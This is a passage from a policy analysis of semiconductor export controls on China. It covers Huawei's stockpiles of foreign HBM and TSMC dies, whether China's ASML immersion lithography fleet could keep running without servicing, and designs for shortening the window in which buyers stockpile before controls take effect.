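| Used for about 300,000 910Bs in late 2024 and 2025 | 1.5 million |
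| Used for about 610,000 910Cs in the same period | 6.1 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |

The amounts used include memory lost in the one in five packages that fail. The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use them up in 2026. Patel and colleagues had expected foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025. The difference suggests that Huawei rationed its memory or that something else also held back production in 2025. On either estimate, the stock lasts between one and two years.

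If the figure of 7 million is right, the last-minute shipments were enough for about 700,000 910Cs after assembly losses. That is almost as many AI chips as Huawei produced in 2025.

By 2026 the memory shortage was affecting Huawei's designs. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, and that half of them will be a new model, the 950PR, which probably uses slower memory that China can make in quantity. The 950PR has the same memory capacity as the 910C but moves data half as fast. Epoch expects another 430,000 chips to be 910Cs made with stockpiled memory and with HBM that smugglers brought in during 2025, and only about 240,000 to use Chinese HBM.

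Forecasts of Chinese HBM production in 2026 differ widely. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910C chips. Grunewald and Akula expected about 7 million stacks from all Chinese makers, enough for about 600,000 chips, but stressed that this was very uncertain. If the higher forecast is right, the stockpile covered most of the time China needed to start making its own HBM. If the lower forecast is right, the stockpile delayed the shortage by about a year.

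### The TSMC dies were a failure of enforcement

Many of the processors in those chips also came from abroad, but through evasion of the controls rather than a longer window. TSMC made large numbers of Ascend dies for a customer that was acting for Huawei, years after the 2020 rule had barred TSMC from making them for Huawei without a licence. Government officials told CSIS that Huawei received more than 2 million dies, and Patel and colleagues put the number at over 2.9 million. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei paid about $500 million for the wafers.

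The American Enterprise Institute describes them as wafers that Huawei imported before US sanctions took effect. CSIS and SemiAnalysis say the sales violated controls already in force, which fits the dates better because TSMC's permission to supply Huawei without a licence had ended in September 2020. An earlier rule or a shorter grace period would therefore not have stopped the sales, but better checks on who was ordering the chips might have. In January 2025, BIS responded with a rule that restricts the production of advanced chips to approved companies.

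Huawei needed both dies and memory to make its AI chips, and it had enough of each for a similar number of chips. At two dies per chip, 2.9 million dies are enough for 1.45 million 910Cs before assembly losses, while 13 million stacks of HBM are enough for about 1.6 million. According to the American Enterprise Institute, most of the roughly 800,000 AI chips that Huawei shipped in 2025 used TSMC's dies. In September of that year, Patel and colleagues expected those dies to run out within nine months. SMIC can make dies to replace them, so memory became the scarcer part.

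It is less clear whether Huawei obtained its memory legally. Baidu and Tencent could lawfully buy HBM from Samsung until the end of December 2024, but Huawei had faced tighter restrictions since August 2020, when BIS extended its rule to most chips made with American technology. Samsung and SK hynix say they stopped selling to Huawei after those controls, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*, a news summary. CSIS says Huawei had ample time to buy HBM legally but may also have used shell companies. Patel and colleagues say Samsung's Chinese customers passed the memory on to Huawei. If so, weak enforcement also accounts for part of the HBM stockpile, though the leaks still explain why the buying peaked in 2024.

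### The four windows compared

The table leaves out the TSMC dies that Huawei obtained through an intermediary, because no window made those sales possible. Each window runs from the first press report or official signal to the last day of unrestricted shipments.

| Case | Cause of the window | Length | Amount bought | How soon the stock ran down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's chips from TSMC, 2020 | Press reports, then 120 days to finish chips already in production | About 7 months | No public count | Date unknown; Huawei could not meet demand for its AI chips |
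| Nvidia A800 and H800, 2023 | Press reports, then 6 days' grace instead of the planned 30 | About 4 months | $5 billion ordered, of which about $1 billion was due in 2023 | Still useful for training in 2025 |
| HBM, mostly from Samsung, 2024 | Official signals and leaks, then 29 days' grace | About 10 months | About 13 million stacks, perhaps 7 million of them in the last month or quarter | Nearly three-quarters of Huawei's share gone by the end of 2025; the rest expected to go in 2026 |
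| Nvidia H20, 2025 | Press reports; no grace period | About 10 weeks | At least $16 billion ordered; $4.6 billion delivered from 27 January to 9 April | Chips last for years; Washington reopened sales within months |

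## How long the stock lasts, and what cutting off servicing would do

Huawei will probably use up its stock of foreign memory chips in 2026, but China's roughly 343 immersion machines can keep printing chips for as long as someone maintains them. CNAS thinks regular servicing could extend their lives to 30 years. That is plausible, since Powers (2023) reported on ASML's website that about 95 percent of the company's older PAS 5500 machines, or some 1,800, were still in use. If ASML stopped servicing the immersion machines, their lifespan would depend on whether China could maintain them without the company, and the harm to China would also depend on how many of them it needs.

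### How many chips the machines can print

The American Enterprise Institute says most of the machines China bought in 2024 can print 275 to 330 wafers an hour. A machine running at the lower rate every hour of the year would make 2.4 million passes, each exposing one wafer once. The 90 machines bought that year could make 216 million passes a year.

The number of immersion exposures a 7-nanometre wafer needs is less certain. About a dozen of its layers need two to four each, which makes 24 to 48. Some of the remaining layers also need an immersion machine, while cheaper dry machines can print the coarser ones. A total of 40 to 60 is a reasonable guess, and 80 is a cautious one, because it assumes that almost every lithography step needs immersion. The 90 machines could process 5.4 million wafers a year at 40 exposures per wafer, 3.6 million at 60, and 2.7 million at 80.

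No factory gets close to these ceilings. The table starts from 60 exposures per wafer and makes deductions that are deliberately harsh.

| Deduction | Assumption | What remains per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 216 million passes, 60 per wafer | 3.6 million wafers |
| Downtime | Machines print 60 percent of the time | 2.2 million wafers |
| Repeated exposures | 30 percent more passes than planned | 1.7 million wafers |
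| Other uses | Only a quarter of the machines make 7-nanometre chips | 0.4 million wafers |
| Faulty chips | 80 large processor dies fit on a wafer, and a fifth of them work | 6.6 million working dies |

The yield of one in five is the lowest estimate for SMIC's 5-nanometre process, so its yield at 7 nanometres should be higher. The downtime, the share of machines and the number of dies per wafer are illustrative.

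Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million dies, according to the American Enterprise Institute. Its reported 800,000 AI chips of 2025 would have needed about as many, at two dies each, though TSMC had made most of those dies. Even after all the deductions, the machines from 2024 alone could print four times the 2026 target. Making 1.6 million working dies takes 100,000 wafers, and five or six machines could do all the immersion exposures. A real factory would need more, because it dedicates machines to particular layers and keeps some in reserve, but still only a small part of the fleet.

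The American Enterprise Institute concludes that China's fleet will "almost certainly" be able to print as many dies as Huawei is targeting. The numbers support a much stronger conclusion, which also weakens the argument that each additional scanner now means more AI chips. The 35 to 65 extra machines that China may have bought because of the Dutch delay matter more for future growth, since printing ten times as many dies would take about 54 machines.

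Other inputs, including HBM, limit Huawei's output first. *중국 반도체 '새 장정' 7년…DUV 장비 자립 시동* (박, 2026), a South Korean news report, cites forecasts that CXMT will struggle to mass-produce even the older HBM3 and HBM3E types for another two to three years. The American Enterprise Institute also names packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit, as a limit. SMIC's low yields and the equipment for the steps between exposures limit output too.

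China also depends on imports for photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer, without which even a scanner in perfect condition is useless. Chinese suppliers hold less than 1 percent of the market for immersion photoresist, according to James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*. Photoresist degrades in storage, so a factory can't stockpile many years' worth.

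### What keeps a machine running

*Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, describes servicing as a constant process of calibrating machines and replacing parts. ASML employs about 10,000 people in customer support, and some of its engineers work full-time inside Chinese factories. Downtime can cost a machine's owner thousands of euros a minute, according to ASML's *Customer support*, so the company uses diagnostic software to predict faults and schedule repairs before a breakdown.

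A machine needs calibration because wear, vibration and small temperature changes shift the alignment between layers. The laser that supplies the light wears out in normal use and needs replacing. It usually comes from Cymer, a Californian company that ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton in Japan. The machine also needs software updates to work at its best.

American law restricts this work more than Dutch or Japanese law does:

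| What the machine needs | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers and calibration | American companies and citizens need a licence to help an advanced Chinese factory | ASML may service machines, with a licence for models on the Dutch control list | Companies may service machines, even types they could no longer sell |
| Lasers and other parts | The same limit applies to American suppliers | ASML may supply spare parts on the same terms | Companies may replace parts as part of servicing |
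| Software and upgrades | A rule of December 2024 also restricts software that adapts machines for multi-patterning | ASML may keep machines running but not substantially improve their performance | No specific limit reported |

The Japanese column and much of the American one follow ChinaTalk's account. The Tom's Hardware article *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* reports the limit on upgrades but does not specify which government set it.

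The Dutch government could stop much of ASML's servicing without writing a new rule, because the licences it grants cover maintenance as well as exports. ASML told Reuters in March 2024 that its licences to service most of its Chinese customers would expire on 31 December that year (BusinessLIVE, 2024). A few weeks later, the Biden administration was reportedly urging the Netherlands to end servicing of advanced machines sold before the Dutch controls (Lim, 2024, *The U.S. reportedly wants the Netherlands to stop fixing advanced chipmaking tools*). In August, Bloomberg's sources expected the Dutch government to let the licences for ASML's best immersion machines lapse (van Gerven, 2024, *ASML faces more restrictions in China*).

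There was no general halt to servicing, and CNAS found ASML still servicing machines in China in December 2025. 虎嗅网's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that the Dutch rules require licences but do not ban all servicing. This is a coverage gap, since the Netherlands and Japan have not adopted the American limit on servicing and may never do so. A bill before the US Congress would try to close it.

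### Would the machines fail within a year?

A chipmaking machine that misses a service doesn't normally stop that day. Its alignment gets worse, it breaks down more often, and the factory throws away more wafers. The claim that China's machines would soon fail without servicing has grown more dramatic as others have repeated it. CNAS says that a cut-off would "significantly degrade" China's fleet of immersion lithography machines in a year, and cites one unnamed expert, who said that ASML needs to service its machines about every six months. The American Enterprise Institute repeats the six-month interval and cites CNAS for it. ChinaTalk then reports that some experts expect all the machines to be inoperable within a year.

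Paul Triolo, an American expert on Chinese technology, told Reuters he thought such a decline would take weeks or months. A machine could also become too imprecise for 7-nanometre chips long before it became useless for 28-nanometre ones. That would suit the US government, which cares most about the advanced chips.

The need for specialised parts is the strongest reason to expect serious trouble. Reuters found no known alternative to ASML's supply of lenses and lasers. Some Chinese engineers may also lack the skill to take a scanner apart safely. TrendForce, a market research firm, relays an unconfirmed report of a mishap during an attempt to reverse-engineer an ASML machine. But reverse engineering is harder than routine maintenance, so the report is weak evidence of whether a local team could keep a machine running.

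Most of the people who do routine maintenance are already in China. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire Chinese engineers locally, and companies in the industry often use subcontractors. ChinaTalk expects these engineers to stay and do the same work for a higher salary if their employers leave. Some specialists travel from the Netherlands, and losing them would hurt more.

Parts are harder to replace than people, but lasers may have more sources than Reuters found. Gigaphoton could continue to supply them if Japan allowed it, and a Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to take over. Unauthorised sellers also sell copied parts. Chinese factories have put spares aside, as the Beijing firm with warehouses full of components seems to have done, and they can take parts from their surplus scanners. If advanced AI chips need only a handful of machines, factories could in principle strip hundreds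 of others for parts.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, also thinks the machines would keep running. He said at an event in November 2026 that someone else would start servicing them under another brand as soon as ASML left (王, 2026, *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转*). He added that this had already happened to other toolmakers, and that their customers' factories kept running normally. ASML would then no longer know how the machines were doing.

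Fouquet has an interest in preventing a ban, since servicing brought in about 20 percent of ASML's revenue in 2023, but the head of a company that sells maintenance would normally want customers to believe they can't do without it. His predecessor, Peter Wennink, was also relaxed about a ban, but because he expected a narrow one to affect only a few Chinese factories, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*.

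The experience with American machines partly supports Fouquet. In 2023, with the American limit on servicing already in force, SMIC made the 7-nanometre processor in Huawei's Mate 60 phone, which CSIS calls a legitimate breakthrough. But China makes etching and deposition machines nearly as good as the best foreign ones, so its engineers already know how such equipment works and can replace some of it. They have no comparable experience with immersion lithography. Reuters noted in 2024 that nobody had tried to run an advanced ASML machine without the company's help.

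#### Older machines with better parts

Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reports that SMIC and other Chinese chipmakers have upgraded older immersion scanners without ASML, using parts bought through secondary channels. Independent engineers, some of them former lithography specialists, install the parts. The upgrades are meant to improve alignment and process more wafers per hour, both of which would increase the number of working chips.

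The upgrades are evidence against CNAS's claim that only ASML can provide the specialised maintenance these machines need. But ASML could still provide basic maintenance during the upgrades, so they don't show that the same engineers could maintain the machines without ASML. The upgrades are also a problem for the controls, because officials can find it hard to tell a replacement part from one that improves the machine. Tom's Hardware expects moderate gains in output and no sudden leap in what the machines can do. @lithos_graphein also credits China's progress to a few basic principles of running a factory that most Western chipmakers aren't willing to follow.

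#### What would settle it

The most useful evidence would be maintenance records for immersion machines that ASML has stopped servicing. The claim of rapid failure would be right, at least for advanced chips, if alignment and hours of operation both fell sharply after the first missed service, and wrong if they held steady for a year. Records for American machines in advanced Chinese factories already cover several years and would also help, though scanners would probably fare worse than those records indicate.

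How long the machines keep working also depends on how often lasers and lenses fail, how many spares Chinese factories hold, and whether an RSLaser light source works in an ASML machine without loss of precision. ASML knows the failure rates from servicing thousands of machines, and its Chinese customers know their own stocks, but neither has published these figures. Without this information, gradual decline is the better forecast. Local engineers can probably keep many machines working for more than a year, though with lower precision and more interruptions.

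### China's own immersion machines

The Chinese government planned to have a domestic immersion machine in production before 2025, according to targets CSIS lists, but production started in 2026. Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in August 2023, plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for SMIC, CXMT and the chipmaker Hua Hong. Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (Reuters, July 2026) says Aishengna absorbed teams from two older lithography companies, SMEE and Yuliangsheng. Two days later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered the first five machines and that factories were testing them.

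Five machines in testing cannot yet replace ASML's. Potkin's source said they needed more tests and were far from matching ASML's models. JP Morgan analysts warned that volume production depends on precision, speed and reliability over thousands of wafers. Aishengna has published no figures for any of these. The closest guide is from the Financial Times, which likened the Yuliangsheng prototype that SMIC began testing in 2025 to an ASML model from 2008.

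The machines also depend on Japan for many critical components. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* says that supply delays have held production to about five machines in 2026. Japan could restrict those components, so a wider round of controls might slow production of the domestic machines while also cutting off servicing of the old ones. Aishengna should have no trouble finding customers, though, because since the end of 2025 Chinese chipmakers have had to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers.

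Forecasts put production in larger numbers much later. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project expected commercial-scale production of Chinese immersion machines in the mid-2030s, and presents the news about Aishengna as a challenge to that forecast. James's headline gives 2038 for the first viable Chinese scanner that can make 7-nanometre chips. The 2026 machines don't refute either date, because a small test series is far from commercial scale. Delivery of 20 working machines in 2027 would be stronger evidence for an earlier date, though that is only about 15 percent of the roughly 130 immersion machines ASML makes in a typical year.

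### Can the stock last until then?

If ASML and the other foreign suppliers stopped servicing at the end of 2026, and Chinese machines became plentiful in 2035, the existing fleet would have to last nine years. The table shows how many of the 343 machines would be left if China lost the same share of its remaining machines each year. The loss rates are hypothetical, since nobody knows the real one.

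| Share lost each year | Left after one year | Left after three years | Left after nine years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 309 | 250 | 133 |
| 20% | 274 | 176 | 46 |
| 35% | 223 | 94 | 7 |
| 50% | 172 | 43 | Fewer than 1 |
| 90% | 34 | Fewer than 1 | None |

On the earlier assumptions, Huawei needs about six machines to make its target of 1.6 million dies. China would still have that many in 2035 if it lost no more than about 36 percent of its fleet each year. To be able to make ten times as many dies in 2035, it could lose no more than about 19 percent a year. So a cut-off could "significantly degrade" the fleet, as CNAS predicts, and Huawei could still continue its current production for several years. Production would stop within a year only if nearly all the machines failed or became too imprecise for 7-nanometre chips.

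Assuming that machines fail at a constant rate may overstate how long China's fleet would last. If every machine needs the same laser and nobody can supply it, the fleet could run for a while on spares and then fail almost all at once. The assumption may also understate how long the fleet would last, because each scrapped machine provides parts for the others and local engineers would get better with practice. Some Chinese-made machines would also arrive before 2035. Aishengna plans to have made about 25 by the end of 2027, and even if each did only half the work of an ASML machine, together they could meet Huawei's present target, provided they are precise enough for 7-nanometre chips.

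China's chip industry as a whole is in a weaker position than Huawei. Those 25 machines would replace less than 4 percent of the fleet's capacity, and most of the existing scanners probably make ordinary chips for products such as cars and household appliances. If Beijing reserved the best machines and the scarce parts for AI chips, a servicing ban would reduce the supply of ordinary chips first.

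## Ways to shorten the window or limit what is bought in it

A government can reduce stockpiling by shortening the window (W in the stock ceiling formula) or by lowering the number of machines a supplier can deliver each month (M). Neither measure takes back a machine that has already arrived. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that, under the American equipment rule of December 2024, a Chinese company can move an imported machine from a warehouse to a factory without a new licence if it bought the machine for that factory. Such a machine has to cross the border before the window closes, but it can be installed later.

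### Secret talks and joint publication

If the United States, the Netherlands and Japan secretly agreed on a rule and published it on the same day, the window would last only as long as any grace period. There is no known case of this for chipmaking equipment. The three governments kept the text of their January 2023 deal secret, but by then the American rule was over three months old, and the Netherlands and Japan still had to write theirs.

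Long talks are hard to keep secret because more officials and companies learn about them over time. Washington also gives some warnings on purpose. In *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), BIS told companies surprised by the October 2022 rules that speeches at its 2022 conference and elsewhere had signalled more controls. Such speeches help exporters plan, but Chinese buyers can read them too.

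Buyers can also guess which controls are coming. CSIS notes that CXMT reportedly began buying equipment to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in February 2024, ten months before the rule and shortly after American commentators had named such equipment as a logical next target. Perfect secrecy within the government would therefore not have closed this window.

Secrecy also makes mistakes more likely, because officials cannot consult the companies that know the machines. The October 2022 rules, for example, restricted machines that deposit cobalt by electroplating but missed those that do the same job by electroless plating. A company pointed this out in a public comment, and BIS closed the gap a year later. BIS can act quickly and still get advice by issuing an interim final rule, which takes effect first and is open to comment afterwards. CSIS favours a similar approach, arguing that simple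 controls with frequent updates work better than an elaborate policy that comes too late.

Governments can also shorten talks by negotiating fewer controls at a time. The United States did not need Japanese or Dutch help to restrict Korean memory chips, so it could have published that part of the December 2024 package months earlier.

### Immediate effect and letters to companies

Making a rule take effect on the day it is published removes only the grace period. For the first Dutch lithography rule, this would have cut the 329-day lag by 63 days. To stop ASML's shipments at that point, the government would also have had to withdraw the company's separate permission to keep shipping until the end of 2023.

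The newest American example is BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule on foreign data centres that rent AI chips to Chinese companies. It took effect three days after BIS released the text on 16 November 2026, whereas buyers had 31 days before the American equipment rule of October 2023 did.

Most of the burden of a sudden rule falls on companies with goods in transit or suppliers in the target country. Officials can help them with narrow exceptions instead of a grace period for everyone. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, the November rule gives certain shipments already in transit 30 days, and gives data centres that already serve Chinese customers 90 days to get a licence. In October 2023, BIS let American and allied toolmakers keep sending certain items to factories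 in China that make parts for them until the end of 2025, to give them time to find suppliers elsewhere. Chinese toolmakers could not use this exception for their own machines, so it did not give the buyers extra time.

BIS can act even faster by writing to individual companies. An "is-informed" letter tells the recipient that certain sales now need a licence, which lets the government skip the lengthy process of writing a rule (The Star, *US companies to halt AI chip shipments to China*, 2026). Nvidia received one on 26 August 2022. It required a licence to export A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia, effective immediately, according to the company's filing, quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022). The general rule followed on 7 October, so the letter ended the window for Nvidia's best chips 42 days early.

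Nvidia said it could lose up to $400 million in sales, according to McGregor's *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* (2022). Washington's letter also unintentionally stopped exports that Nvidia needed to finish developing the H100. The government authorised those exports a day after Nvidia disclosed the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US Govt Approval for H100 Circuit Exports* (2022). The government also let Nvidia support American users of the A100 until March 2023 and handle orders through its Hong Kong facility until September 2023.

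A letter from the Commerce Department binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor without one can take over the order. In April 2026, the department wrote to at least a handful of toolmakers about two facilities of the Chinese chipmaker Hua Hong. The Standard's *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments* names Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA as likely recipients. The ban on some shipments applied at once, according to *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Reuters had reported only a month earlier that a Hua Hong subsidiary was developing 7-nanometre chips and wanted to make a few thousand wafers a month by the end of the year.

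That response was fast, but it closed only the American part of the window. Hua Hong can still order many kinds of machine from Tokyo Electron if Japan permits the sale. A quick American letter can even lengthen the lag, because it brings forward the American control but not the allied one.

### Covering the time until an ally acts

An ally that has decided to restrict some machines, but not yet which ones, could require a licence for the whole category until it works out the technical limits. Officials could approve ordinary orders and hold back unusually large ones. If the Dutch government had done this for all immersion machines on 8 March 2023, when it announced its plans, the window for the newer models would have lasted 152 days instead of 329. The NXT:1980i would have needed a licence 18 months earlier than it did.

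The paperwork would have been manageable, since the ministry expected only 24 applications at first under its narrower rule. The bigger burden would have been on ASML, which would not have known for months which orders it could fill. Neither the Netherlands nor Japan tried this in 2023.

The United States similarly describes its own equipment controls as temporary. Many companies objected that Congress prefers multilateral controls and that BIS should have won agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement first. BIS replied that the threat was urgent and that its controls applied "pending adoption" there. But Russia can block adoption indefinitely, and an American licence requirement does not by itself stop a Dutch or Japanese sale.

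#### The zero threshold of October 2023

To stop allied sales as well, the United States can apply its own export controls to an ally's machines until the ally controls them itself. In October 2023 it did this for immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres, including the NXT:1980i. For machines that the buyer would use to make advanced chips, BIS removed the de minimis threshold, the share of US content below which a foreign-made product is exempt from US controls. The threshold still applies to exports from a country that has put the machine on its own control list.

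The US rule took effect on 17 November 2023, 295 days before the Dutch government listed the machines on 7 September 2024. Without the US rule, advanced Chinese factories could have bought the NXT:1980i freely during that time.

The total number of machines going to China still rose in 2024, though the rule may have kept some of them out of the most advanced factories.

The condition for handing control back was also weak, because an ally only had to list the machine and did not have to refuse any licences. After the Dutch listing, Dutch officials decided whether to allow the exports, and sales continued at about the same rate.

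#### The FDPR with exemptions

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to chipmaking equipment. One part of the extension covers the most advanced machines for any buyer in China. For lithography, CSIS puts the threshold at about the performance of ASML's NXT:2000i. The other part covers a much longer list of machines, but only for certain companies on the Entity List. BIS presumes that any machine containing a chip meets the rule's requirement for a link to US technology, because nearly every chip factory uses American tools.

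This removes the lag completely for machines shipped from countries without an exemption, including South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel. A country can escape the part on advanced machines by adopting equivalent controls, which means listing the same machines and applying the same licensing policy. But the 33 exempt countries do not have to meet that test. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, they belong to multilateral export control groups and have the authority to control important machines. They may not use that authority, so a new lag can still arise in the Netherlands or Japan.

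The rule did close a way around Dutch and Japanese law by covering ASML and Tokyo Electron machines shipped from countries without an exemption, such as Malaysia. CSIS notes that ASML was threatening to leave the Netherlands in early 2024, and argues that allies have some reason to be grateful for a rule that makes such a move less attractive.

The exemption is also meant to reward countries for joining the trilateral deal. It may not tempt South Korea, which, according to CSIS, might prefer to let American law restrict its companies because that would reduce the risk of Chinese retaliation. American law would still stop the shipments if South Korea stayed out of the deal.

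#### Resentment and replacement

American control over foreign goods irritates the allies whose help Washington needs. In *Tech War or Phony War?* (2023), a study of the controls' first year, Douglas Fuller calls the zero threshold the "ugly unilateral side" of a joint policy, because the United States is using it to tell ASML and Nikon that it has a veto over their exports. He adds that ASML's machines contain significant American content. An ally that resents the pressure can add a machine to its control list and then grant export licences generously.

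Toolmakers can also replace their American parts. Many companies warned BIS that its rules would encourage foreign firms to redesign their products to avoid American ones, which would harm American suppliers and weaken the controls over time. A zero threshold gives ASML and Nikon a reason to do this, because it doesn't cover machines with no controlled American content. Avoiding the 2024 rule this way is much harder, because the toolmaker would also have to find chips made without American equipment.

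If American, Dutch and Japanese companies all stop selling at once, the orders go to Chinese toolmakers, which were already growing. Fuller reports that their share of deposition machines bought by Chinese contract chipmakers rose from 8.5 percent in 2020 to 25 percent in the first ten months of 2022, a period almost entirely before the October 2022 rules. A long window keeps orders with foreign companies, but CSIS argues that it also helps China become independent, since a chipmaker with a stockpile can wait for domestic machines to improve. The case for a short window is clearest for immersion lithography, because China had no machine of its own to sell in 2023.

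### Revoking licences and capping purchases

At the end of 2023, the Dutch government tried to limit deliveries directly by revoking part of ASML's licence for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), published on 1 January, says this affected a small number of customers in China. ASML had to cancel some shipments, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chip industry giant ASML blocked by US, Netherlands from shipping equipment* (2024). Neither source gives the number of machines.

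The revocation of ASML's export licence probably stopped few machines, since ASML expected no material effect on its 2023 results. The licence would have allowed shipments only until the end of the year. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft counts 22 NXT:2050i machines in China that the revocation did not keep out. Revoking the licence earlier could have stopped more machines.

Revoking a licence stops sales that both companies had reason to think were settled. China's foreign ministry urged the Netherlands to honour its contractual obligations, the South China Morning Post reports. Revocation also makes the buyer want its other machines delivered as soon as possible. BIS was more lenient in October 2023. It left existing licences valid unless it revoked them, and let applicants for new ones cite a signed contract in their favour. This protects sellers, but it also rewards buyers who sign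 contracts before a rule appears.

A government can prevent stockpiling, however long the window lasts, by capping a buyer's purchases at its normal number of machines, so that M equals N in the formula. The buyer can still purchase machines at its normal rate, so a cap makes sense mainly while governments are preparing a stricter rule.

There seems to be no published case of a government capping exports of chips or chipmaking machines based on past purchases. The November 2026 rule on data centres sets a limit that doesn't depend on customers' past use. Its new licence requirement applies if a data centre provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Morrison Foerster explains that linked data centres count as one, which makes it harder for an operator to stay under the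 limit by splitting its business.

A cap on machines would need similar protection, because SMIC and other large chipmakers have many subsidiaries. The Dutch government could avoid the problem by limiting ASML's total shipments to China, but it would still have to choose a baseline:

| Cap on immersion machines for 2024 and 2025 | Machines allowed | Reduction from the estimated 179 |
|---|---|---|
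| Yearly purchases of 2021 and 2022 | 30 to 40 | About 140 to 150 |
| Purchases of 2023 | 100 to 120 | About 60 to 80 |

ASML's backlog makes the first baseline too strict a measure of normal purchases, and stockpiling makes the second too generous. A government would also have to use a baseline period that ended before anyone expected a cap, because otherwise companies would buy more to get a larger quota.

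Officials would need good data on deliveries, and BIS has already designed a way to collect them. An exception in the December 2024 package lets certain factories on the Entity List buy equipment for older chips. The seller must notify BIS 45 days before shipping, giving the buyer's name, the price and the expected date, and must report within 30 days of installing the machine. BIS expected 306 notices a year, although only one company qualified at first. With similar reports on all of ASML's machines, officials could check the company's denial that any are sitting in crates.

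### When officials grant the licences

All these methods depend on licence requirements stopping sales. Fuller argues that in the first year after October 2022 they often did not, because BIS approved licences too freely. In his view, this loose licensing mattered more than how strictly the rules were worded. He calls SMIC's 7-nanometre processor for Huawei's Mate 60 phone a direct result of it.

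Fuller's main evidence is a September 2023 interview with an anonymous source close to American toolmakers. The source said that BIS was widely approving licences with little regard for its own technical standards. Fuller also notes that Applied Materials and Lam Research sold less to China for almost three quarters after the rules appeared, then much more in the third quarter of 2023. The memory maker YMTC, which went on the Entity List in December 2022, had a harder time getting licences than SMIC or CXMT, so BIS could be strict when it chose to.

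Some of the equipment reached SMIC under false pretences. According to Fuller, SMIC ordered machines for its older factories, but could plausibly use them only in its advanced factory in Shanghai. Outside vendors, some probably SMIC subsidiaries, bought spare parts for the same factory. One vendor was next to SMIC's Beijing plant. Officials who approved such orders may have been careless, or SMIC may have deceived them.

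One anonymous interview is weak evidence for a claim about a whole agency, and the jump in sales may partly come from purchases by factories that make older chips, which often needed no licence. The claim about Huawei's phone is also too strong, because CSIS dates SMIC's first sales of 7-nanometre chips to July 2022 at the latest, before the rules that BIS was supposedly applying too loosely. Loose licensing may have helped SMIC make more of these chips, but it cannot explain how SMIC learned to make them.

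The broader point has better support. Industry sources told CSIS that another BIS practice, issuing advisory opinions, had greatly expanded legal equipment sales to China. The bureau can use an opinion to declare, for example, that a factory does not make advanced chips. It rarely publishes these opinions, and other departments generally have no say in them. The continued Dutch sales of the NXT:1980i under licence are also consistent with the broader point.

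For immersion machines in 2022, however, the wording mattered more. Fuller himself says the American definition covered no existing immersion machine, so officials had no applications to refuse.

Fuller is more critical of a later change in wording. In 2023 BIS replaced "capable of" with "designed" in several definitions, partly to match Japan's rules. BIS says the old phrase could have accidentally covered machines for older chips. Fuller thinks the new one lets companies sell machines that can make advanced chips but weren't designed to, and he cites Japan's strong exports after July 2023 as a sign of this. Those exports could also reflect Japanese licences. Neither government has published the counts of applications and approvals for each factory that would show how much was due to the wording and how much to licensing.

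### The same control under three designs

The invented timeline for Machine A shows how much the main designs could shorten the window or limit purchases. Counting from the leak, the American rule takes effect in month 9, the United States reaches a deal with the ally in month 13, the ally publishes its rule in month 18, and the last machine ships in month 23.

As in the earlier example, the buyer normally takes 3 machines a month and the allied seller can deliver 7.5, so the buyer can stockpile 4.5 a month. If the buyer is certain it will lose access, it wants about 81 extra machines, because the 82nd would be worth only the $9 million it costs to buy early.

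The table compares the original sequence with three other designs:

- Immediate effect: the ally applies its rule on publication in month 18 and revokes existing licences.
- Cap: from the deal in month 13, the ally limits the buyer to its normal 3 machines a month until its rule stops sales.
- American jurisdiction: from month 9, American law also covers the ally's machines, with no grace period.

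| Design | Extra deliveries end | Extra machines if the seller has them ready | Extra machines if each takes a year to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sequence | Month 23 | 81 | 49.5 |
| Immediate effect | Month 18 | 81 | 27 |
| Cap | Month 13 | 58.5 | 4.5 |
| American jurisdiction | Month 9 | 40.5 | 0 |

If the seller has machines ready, removing the last five months of the window doesn't reduce the stockpile, because the buyer already has the 81 machines it wants by month 18 (4.5 a month for 18 months). It could get up to 103.5 in the full 23 months but doesn't need them. If each machine takes a year to build, extra deliveries start only in month 12. Making the controls take effect immediately then cuts the stockpile almost by half, and the cap and American jurisdiction each prevent all or nearly all of it.

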